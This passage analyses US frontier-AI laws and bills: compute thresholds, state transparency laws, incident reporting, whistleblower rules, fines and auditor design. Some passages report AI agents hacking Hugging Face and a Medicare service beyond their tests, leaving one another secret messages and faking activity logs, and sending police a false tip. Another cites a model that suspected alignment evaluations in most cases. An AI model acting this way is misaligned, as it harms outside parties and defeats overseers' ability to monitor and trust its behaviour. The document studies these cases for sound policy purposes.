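A developer can also increase the computation a model uses to answer a question. A thousand-token answer from the trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. Working through a million tokens before answering takes a thousand times as many, and may let the model solve problems it gets wrong when it answers quickly. Training computation is the same in both cases, so a threshold based on it misses this difference. A capability test could detect the difference if the law required evaluators to give the model as much computation as a determined user could buy.

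### Four companies under the June draft

Suppose a company took in $10 billion last year and has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer, so every duty in the draft applies to it. But those duties concern only frontier models, so the company could sell a model distilled from this one to millions of people without publishing a risk report for the distilled model.

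A laboratory that has raised $3 billion and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but sold nothing, has no obligations under the frontier rules. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so the laboratory falls below the $50 million revenue floor and doesn't even have to report the theft of its model.

The floor probably does little to protect small businesses, because training is so expensive. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 28 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations, so a single run would cost $56 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A company with less than $50 million in annual revenue can hardly pay for that out of sales, so among companies that train from scratch, the floor mostly exempts those with rich backers.

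The draft also counts affiliates' revenue, which would bring in a laboratory that a large company controls. But it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary" and doesn't mention direct control, so, read literally, it might not count the revenue of a parent that owns the laboratory directly. The July bill uses the same wording.

The July bill removes the floor for basic duties, so this laboratory would have to report incidents. It would still be exempt from the heavier duties, which apply only to "large" developers, those with both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue. Dropping the revenue condition from that tier would apply the heavier duties to this laboratory too.

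The two bills also differ in how soon they cover a laboratory that starts selling. The June draft goes by the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that launched a product in January 2028 and earned $2 billion that year would first qualify in January 2029. The July bill goes by the past 36 months, and a laboratory's status is reassessed on the first day of every month. At the same rate of sales, the laboratory would pass $50 million in about nine days and count as large from the start of February 2028.

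A start-up might adapt another firm's published model for legal work. Training the original took 2 × 10^26 operations, and the adaptation takes 10^22 more, or 0.005% of the original. If the start-up earns $5 million a year, the $50 million floor exempts it, and this is the best argument for having a floor. If it earns $60 million, it is unclear whether the law covers it. The adapted model took more than 10^26 operations in total, but it is debatable whether the start-up "trained" a frontier model or only modified one.

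The July bill makes the problem worse. It counts changes that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model" and sets no minimum threshold for basic duties, so even the $5 million start-up might have to file reports. Congress could avoid this by counting only the computation that a developer adds when modifying a model. Similarly, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a developer that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original computation. Here, a third would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, far more than the start-up used.

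Suppose a foreign company earns $2 billion a year, trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and publishes its weights (the trained parameters), so that anyone can download and run it. The June draft has no nationality test, so on paper the company is a large frontier developer with the same duties as an American one. Publishing the weights also counts as deployment, because the definition includes making a model available for others to copy.

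Collecting a fine is harder if the company has no American staff or assets. The draft doesn't bind American firms that host the model for customers, because they didn't train it. Legislators could cover such models by putting some duties on whoever offers them commercially in the United States. They would have to limit those duties to what a host can know, since it may have no records of how the developer trained the model.

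### Noticing and correcting a bad threshold

A threshold fails if it covers nobody, or if it covers so many companies that the agency can't read their reports. It can also fail less obviously, by creating a tier with no one in it. Under the June draft, the only companies subject to just the lighter duties are those with revenue between $50 million and $500 million, and few companies that size are likely to train a frontier model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the July bill's top tier would hold roughly five companies. That may be the right number for the strictest duties, but one company's restructuring could remove a fifth of the tier.

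Developers may also keep their training runs just below the threshold. If several announced models trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and hardly any announced 1.05 × 10^26, the threshold would probably be influencing their decisions. They might be training smaller models, which could be harmless, or shifting work into distillation or other steps that don't count toward the threshold. The agency would struggle to detect this because developers below the threshold file nothing. If developers had to file a one-page notice for any training run above half the threshold, the agency could compare the number of runs just above and just below it.

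Someone has to be able to change a threshold once it starts to fail. Fixed numbers give companies certainty and keep the decision with elected legislators, but Congress may take years to revise them. The June draft limits the harm from outdated numbers by ending its transparency rules after three years unless Congress renews them. Until then, the agency can only recommend new definitions.

The computation threshold may become outdated within the three years before the rules expire. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 by the end of that period. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model with an eighth of the computation set by the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring more companies over 10^26, some with models no longer close to the most capable.

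These trends call for opposite changes to a compute threshold. It should fall over time if legislators want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, and rise if they want to cover only the few leading developers. The July FRONTIER Act has the first aim. It tells the Commerce Department to set thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms, but it then allows the department only to raise them. If officials found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, they would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

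The rest of that procedure is sound. The department must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish its reasons, and any change takes effect at least 180 days after it becomes final. Congress could keep those safeguards and let the department raise or lower the compute threshold within fixed limits, say between 10^25 and 10^27. Companies would know the lowest threshold they might face, and officials could respond to a more dangerous model trained with less computing power without waiting for a new law.

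## Requiring safety plans, disclosure and incident reports

At a minimum, a law can require the developers it covers to write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish it, follow it, and tell the government when something goes badly wrong. California has required this since January 1, 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. None of the three requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model. California's law, the only one in force so far, penalizes large developers that fail to make required disclosures, make false statements, or break their own rules.

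### From SB 1047 to three state laws

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that went much further. Developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before they began training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and put safeguards that were subject to outside audit in place before release. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed these duties in its analysis of the bill's successor. The shutdown requirement was among the most controversial, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS.

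Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and he vetoed the bill in late September 2024. His two main reasons were that the rules were not based on enough evidence about where AI was heading, and that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" (veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Critics had also warned that the bill's fixed threshold could become obsolete, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

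The first reason is somewhat inconsistent with SB 53, which he signed a year later, because that law also selects models by the computation used to train them. The second reason had more influence. Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and SB 53 follows their advice to begin with disclosure. The bill left out the shutdown requirement from the start. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement for annual outside audits beginning in 2030, but they later removed it.

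New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was also narrowed after it passed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which requires the outside audits that the other two states had dropped.

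CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while those that matched industry practice became law. This helps explain why these laws passed and why their critics think they change little.

### What a developer has to do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects. These include how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages models that its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

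Developers must report on each new model by the day of its release. A smaller frontier developer's report contains little more than basic product information: the model's intended uses, its languages and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer picks.

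Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misstate how well they are following their own plans. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

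The New York and Illinois laws follow the same outline. Their differences are mostly in timing and enforcement.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
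| Whistleblower clause | Yes, for staff who handle these risks | None | Yes |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the New York penalty. For Illinois, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the penalties, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the staggered dates, and a statement by the Illinois Senate Democrats gives the deadlines. Illinois can also charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law, which matters because an agency needs staff to read what companies submit.

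In Congress, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill in June 2026 that covers only reporting. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, and the department would have 48 hours to report the most serious ones to congressional leaders, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

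If a developer discovered a reportable incident on March 1, 2027, it would have to report it to New York and Illinois by March 4. It would have until March 8 under Moran's bill and until March 16 under California's law. A company that operates in all three states will therefore work to New York and Illinois's 72-hour deadline. A report written in three days will often be thin or partly wrong, but California already lets developers file an amended report, and any law with a short deadline should do the same.

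California's law also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of the state's. A federal law could take the same approach to avoid duplicate reports, whether or not Congress overrides state law.

### Which incidents count

The deadlines matter much less than the definition of an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require that harm has already happened: death or injury from stolen or altered weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

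Nobody died when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterward were not reportable either.

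The state may have given up too easily on the fourth category, which requires no injury. The category covers deception of the developer, and exempts it only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking. Later in August, after Snow had spoken, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A state lawyer could argue that this was deception outside any test of deception. OpenAI could still answer that the episode did not show a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, a phrase the law does not define.

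An earlier version would have left less room for argument about which incidents to report. In the draft described by the committee's July 2025 analysis, the theft of weights was reportable even if no one was hurt, and loss of control counted if it damaged property. Amendments then narrowed several categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis published by the California Legislature in September 2025.

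OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August 2026 to widen SB 53 again. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. That may be true, but it is a weak objection, because OpenAI's own conduct had shown that the law lacked this duty.

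The table applies the three definitions to events from 2026 and to a hypothetical theft. The entries are interpretations of the wording, and a court might read it differently.

| Event | SB 53 as enacted | July 2025 draft | OpenAI's proposed addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models hack Hugging Face | No, according to the state; arguable as deception | Probably | Yes |
| Model enters an Australian Medicare service | No | Only if it caused a loss or deceived the developer | Depends on whether it could have exposed confidential data |
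| Model sends police a false murder tip | No | Unlikely | No |
| Thief copies a model's weights, nobody hurt | No | Yes | No |

The last row is the most troubling because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it indefinitely. The government should ideally learn of a theft before anyone dies. SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers thefts of weights that damage property, so the drafters had broader wording available.

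A better definition would depend on what the model or the thief did, regardless of the damage. It could cover any theft of weights, any unauthorized entry by a model into an outside system, and any successful evasion of the developer's monitoring. The drawback is the number of reports, since models that work on the open internet may do small forbidden things every day. To limit the burden, a law could require a one-paragraph notice of each event and a full report only on the serious ones. It should also require developers to notify the victim. Under SB 53, developers report to the state, and Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

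### Protecting employees who speak up

Reporting duties depend on someone inside the company admitting that an incident happened. If managers decide that an event doesn't meet the definition of an incident, only an employee is likely to reveal it.

SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the employees it covers. A developer can't use a contract or policy to stop them from warning the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it and brief directors every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the warning contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the warning.

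But the act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this limit to late amendments. An engineer on a training team who notices that someone has switched off a monitor may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of law, but when a statute requires only disclosure, a company can do something dangerous without violating it.

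The July 2025 draft would also have protected contractors and barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms that assess catastrophic risk from going to the authorities. The enacted law does neither. Agreements with developers can restrict what outside assessors examine. METR and Redwood, for example, agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

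The dispute over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR before OpenAI fired him points to another gap in SB 53, whose list of protected recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. A law that relies on evaluators should add them to the list and require them to keep trade secrets confidential.

### The first year in California

The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to, as the act states. The act made it possible to sue a developer for failing to follow its own framework.

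In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). The two sides disagreed partly over what OpenAI's safety plan meant, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it appears to have imposed no SB 53 penalty by early December.

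Nobody outside the government can say how many incidents companies have reported. Developers file reports through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state's first summary, with names removed and figures combined, is not due until 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Her committee is responsible for this area, so her uncertainty suggests that the law is not yet informing legislators very well.

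After the Hugging Face hack, state officials turned to older laws. In August, Alabama began investigating whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer-protection laws, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation. He also has a binding agreement from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring that includes security commitments, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026), which cites a Politico report. The agreement gives him leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over its rivals.

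In September, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois asked the companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). These legislators came from all three states with frontier laws, and their request for voluntary promises suggests they expected those laws to do little about the problem they faced.

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was running for Congress when he said it would have covered the hack, but he has a point about audits, which could have brought outsiders into OpenAI without the company's invitation. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna still prefers a federal regulator.

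### What a fine costs a large developer

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. That is about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, the company takes in the equivalent of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million in roughly eight minutes, and the $3 million that Illinois can fine a repeat offender in about 23 minutes.

A flat maximum penalty takes a much larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A developer with annual revenue of about $500 million, just enough to count as large, earns $1 million in about 17 and a half hours. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but it sets no civil penalty if a developer below that threshold fails to do so. The well-funded laboratory with no sales described in the previous section could ignore the duty without risking a fine.

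The fine also looks small compared with what a developer could gain from breaking its plan. If following the plan delayed a new model by a week, and that model would raise Anthropic's revenue by just 1%, the delay would cost the company about $13 million, 13 times the maximum fine for breaking the plan.

Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* notes that the June federal draft would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that reported an incident three weeks late could owe $21 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. The $21 million is still less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue, but because the fine grows daily, a company that misses the deadline on day three still has a reason to report on day four. Daily fines work less well for one-time violations, such as a false statement in a model report. Drafters would have to specify whether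 the violation ends on the day of the statement or continues until the company corrects it.

Neither amount is close to the fine of more than $2 billion that made testing worthwhile in the earlier two-company example. A fine of $1 million a day would take about five and a half years to reach that level. A maximum set as a share of revenue could allow a fine that large immediately, since 3% of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its latest quarterly rate, is about $2 billion. Such a maximum would suit deliberate lies and knowing breaches of a plan. It would be absurd for late paperwork, and it would give companies a strong reason not to look for incidents.

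Small fines may still have some effect, because a lawsuit by the Attorney General would bring bad publicity and could force a company to hand over internal documents. Those consequences might worry its executives more than the fine.

### A weak plan, honestly followed

The main objection to these laws is that a company can satisfy them with a poor plan. SB 53 sets no particular standards. It requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained to Fortune (2026) about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". By his account, a company must adopt a plan, but it can choose the plan and change it when it likes, as long as it is honest about it.

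The law gives a careful company some reason to make its safety plan vaguer, because developers can be fined for breaking their plans. One developer might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon until two outside teams have failed to break its safeguards, while another promises to "take test results into account" before release. If each releases a dangerous model after a single hurried test, only the first has broken its plan. The July 2025 draft would have required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail", but the enacted text requires them only to describe how they "approach" each subject.

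A company can also change its plan when it becomes inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group cited by KQED, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 allows such changes as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company could drop a safeguard and release a model weeks before explaining why.

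Defenders of disclosure reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) writes that officials risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later. AEI also considers mandated transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

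The reply is strongest for the published plans. Someone injured by a model can use the developer's plan to show a court that the developer knew of the danger and had promised a precaution, and SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies intact. A legislator can compare five plans and require what the best one contains. Even a vague plan is useful, because it is evidence that the company would not commit to anything specific.

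It is weaker for incidents, because the people who need the facts mostly don't get them. An insurer setting a price wants to know how often each developer loses control of a model and what it costs. California will publish only combined, anonymous figures, and only for events that meet its narrow definition. The facts that alarmed legislators in 2026 came from company announcements, victims and investigators to whom OpenAI had given access on its own terms. Disclosures informed policy that year, but most of the important ones weren't required by SB 53.

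Several changes would keep the approach light but make it harder to evade. A law could require each plan to state its danger thresholds, how the company will test for them and what it will do if a model reaches one, so that an outsider could tell whether the company had broken the plan. The law could also require companies to publish any change that weakens a plan some weeks before it takes effect, except in emergencies. The state could publish incident reports after a delay, naming the company but leaving out security details.

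California may soon revisit these requirements. On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), which the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, thinks would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been at the start. The aims of the wider group of bills introduced that day include independent oversight of developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Without such oversight, even when a plan is precise, the state has to rely on the developer's own account of whether it ran the tests and what they found.

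## Choosing who checks the developer's claims

An outside checker can examine whether a developer followed its safety plan, or whether the plan was good enough. Checking compliance resembles ordinary auditing, since it mostly means comparing records with promises. Judging the plan itself requires testing a frontier model and interpreting the results, and few people can do this.

The June draft would have one licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organization, judge a developer's plan and certify that the developer follows it. The July FRONTIER Act splits these jobs. Every large developer would hire an auditor to certify that it follows its plan, and the very large ones would also hire a licensed verifier to judge the plan. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute.

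### Three kinds of checker

Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act also rely on licensed verifiers. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Under the White House Accord, each company picks its own auditor by December 31. The table uses the July FRONTIER Act as its example of the licensed verifier.

| | Licensed private verifier | Government evaluator inside the company | Auditor under the Accord |
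|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The developer, from a list licensed by the Commerce Department | The government | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer | The government, unless Congress charges developers a fee | The developer |
| What the checker may see | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as reasonably necessary | Each model before internal or outside use; the rest depends on the final text | Whatever the company agrees to |
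| How often it reports | At least every six months | Before each deployment | No set interval |
| Who gets the findings | The Commerce Department and the developer, at the same time | The Commerce Department | A committee of the company's board |

The case for private verifiers is that they know more than a government office and can grow faster. Policy Gradients adds that competition gives them a reason to improve. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, argues, however, that a market of private assessors would have to start from nothing, and that with roughly five frontier developers to check, a government team might be faster and more independent. Khan also notes that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that private auditors cannot obtain, but accepts that the government lacks the developers' methods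 and much of their talent.

For five companies, Khan has the better argument. It would be much weaker for fifty.

Government evaluators can lose their independence too. People who work in a company's offices for years depend on its staff for information, and some will hope for a job there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and limits each inspector to seven years at any one plant. An AI law could set a much shorter limit. Evaluators employed by the Commerce Department also answer to a political appointee, who may want a favored company's model to pass.

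Where checkers work and who employs them are separate choices. In September, Schiff called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies", but the bill he introduced in December relies on private verifiers. California lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Auditors based there permanently see daily practice, which is harder for a company to stage than what it shows during a visit.

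Massachusetts could act before Congress does. Under a provision that the state's senators approved in July, outside evaluators would have to check the most capable models for catastrophic risks (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The provision is part of an economic development bill. The House version omits it, and the bill fails if the two chambers don't agree by January 5, 2027.

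### One audit, from license to lawsuit

Under the June draft, an auditor of a covered developer would first apply to CAISI for a license. CAISI could revoke the license if the auditor lost its independence or its methods became obsolete, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

The July text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, specifies what an applicant must submit, including its proposed tests, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. Officials, who may know less about testing than the applicant does, must find every element of the plan adequate before granting a license.

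The developer then hires a licensed auditor and gives the auditor access to its records. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports the June draft, compares the process to a crash test. According to the piece, the draft has the auditor monitor risk continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. CAISI decides how much risk is acceptable, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts.

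The July bill puts a definition of acceptable risk in the statute instead. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 billion, so on a simple reading, a model with that risk passes if its anticipated benefits exceed $10 billion. This means the auditor may accept more danger from a model that looks more valuable. The definition also leaves open whether the developer's own profits count as benefits, and how an auditor should weigh deaths against benefits. Congress could avoid much of this by setting a maximum risk that applies regardless of a model's benefits.

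The July bill also has the more detailed timetable for correcting problems. If the developer receives a critical report on March 1, 2029, it has until March 15 to tell the auditor what it has done or will do. The auditor then has seven days, until March 22, to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By March 31, the developer must send the department its response with the auditor's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

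But that timetable doesn't require the developer to fix anything. The developer only has to describe the action it "intends to take", which could be very little. The bill fines developers up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor, denying it access or skipping a report, but sets no fine for rejecting the auditor's advice. The department must write rules on when correction is mandatory, but the bill doesn't specify what those rules should contain. Congress would do better to settle this itself, because those rules will determine whether the auditor's opinion has any force.

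The deadlines are shorter if new information undermines an earlier report. The developer then has seven days to answer the auditor and 21 days to respond to the department. The auditor must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary may suspend the model.

The June draft protects an auditor from claims for losses caused by a model it audited. The July bill makes one exception, for death or serious physical injury caused by the auditor's willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital network that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the auditor for that loss, even if the auditor had knowingly lied. The bill forbids such lies, but the main punishment is losing its license. General laws against false statements to the government might also apply.

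Giving auditors some protection from liability is reasonable, since one catastrophe could cost many times an audit firm's assets and perhaps no insurer would cover it. But the protection could apply only to honest mistakes. A law could make auditors liable for knowing or reckless falsehoods, up to a fixed multiple of their fees, without driving careful firms out of the market.

The most serious gap in the July bill is that verification could start late or never. If the bill became law in January 2027, the licensing rules would be due that July. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the department licenses the first one with room for a client. Even if the department licensed that verifier in July 2027, the first six-monthly report might not arrive until January 2029. The bill also sets no deadline for granting the first license, so if nobody qualifies, the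 duty never begins. A clause sending in government evaluators if no verifier is ready by a fixed date would solve this.

### When the client pays

Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen therefore risked losing more than $50 million a year if it challenged Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years, and Andersen collapsed too.

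Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Companies still pay for their own audits. The board's staff reported that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The staff choose many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, financial auditors have a century of practice and agreed accounting rules, which AI auditors lack.

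The July FRONTIER Act borrows some of these protections. A company's compliance auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result of the audit. For the licensed verifiers, who make the harder judgments, the bill leaves conflicts of interest to later rules. Those rules must secure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry", although nearly all of a verifier's income may come from that industry. The top tier has only five companies, so a verifier may have few clients, and one with two equal clients would lose half its revenue if either left.

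It can help if auditors aren't paid directly by the companies they check. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Some factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors as usual. For others, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. False reports that a factory met the standard fell by 80%, and the factories polluted less. The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most, and measuring pollution is easier than evaluating an AI model. But Congress could adopt all of these changes, with developers paying into a fund and the department assigning the verifier.

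Random assignment works only if there are enough auditors to choose from. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, so these governments may all be recruiting from the same small group. Many people in that group have worked for a frontier developer or hope to, so a strict independence rule would exclude some of the best qualified.

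Politics could shrink the pool of evaluators further. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the research on AI risk. The concern is legitimate, because an evaluator's views on AI risk could bias its judgment. But having evaluators disclose their funding and publish their test methods would address it better than a test of beliefs, which the next administration could use against a different group.

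### METR at Anthropic

Even when a company cooperates and the evaluator is skilled, the public can be left unable to check much of the assessment. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

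Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, because competitors could learn what to copy from a detailed account of how AI accelerates research. But readers, including legislators deciding whether such acceleration needs a law, now have to take METR's estimate largely on trust.

METR, which had access to Anthropic's data, concluded in a separate review of the company's August risk report that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. That finding is the best argument in this episode for requiring developers to give outsiders such access. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we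 have observed from current models". Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't judge how much the current models have contributed.

Anthropic could have refused METR access altogether. A developer can also narrow an investigation without refusing it, as OpenAI did when it limited what METR and Redwood could examine after the Hugging Face hack. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to grant the access a verifier reasonably needs, and the verifier would have to describe any material limits in its report.

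The bill would also let the Commerce Department and the Attorney General see the full report on request. The developer could redact the public version to protect trade secrets or security. If a federal official, or a state attorney general who has opted in, thinks a redaction is too broad, the Commerce Department would have to review it within 30 days. This is a sensible compromise for evidence like Anthropic's, though members of Congress and outside researchers could not request a review. OpenAI's proposal has a larger gap because, as Khan points out, its annual audit would check whether a company follows its plan, but not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified.

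### What a passed test proves

If an auditor with full access runs 1,000 tests and the model behaves well in every one, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule that divides 3 by the number of tests. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. Most would be harmless, but a law about catastrophes is meant to address the rare ones that aren't. More tests would reduce this uncertainty, as long as the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

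Models may behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

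The figure means that in almost all of the evidence, the model had considered the possibility that it was being tested. It does not show that the model behaved deceptively in 96% of cases, or in any. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. Some models may also suspect tests during real work, in which case testing and real work would differ less than the figure suggests.

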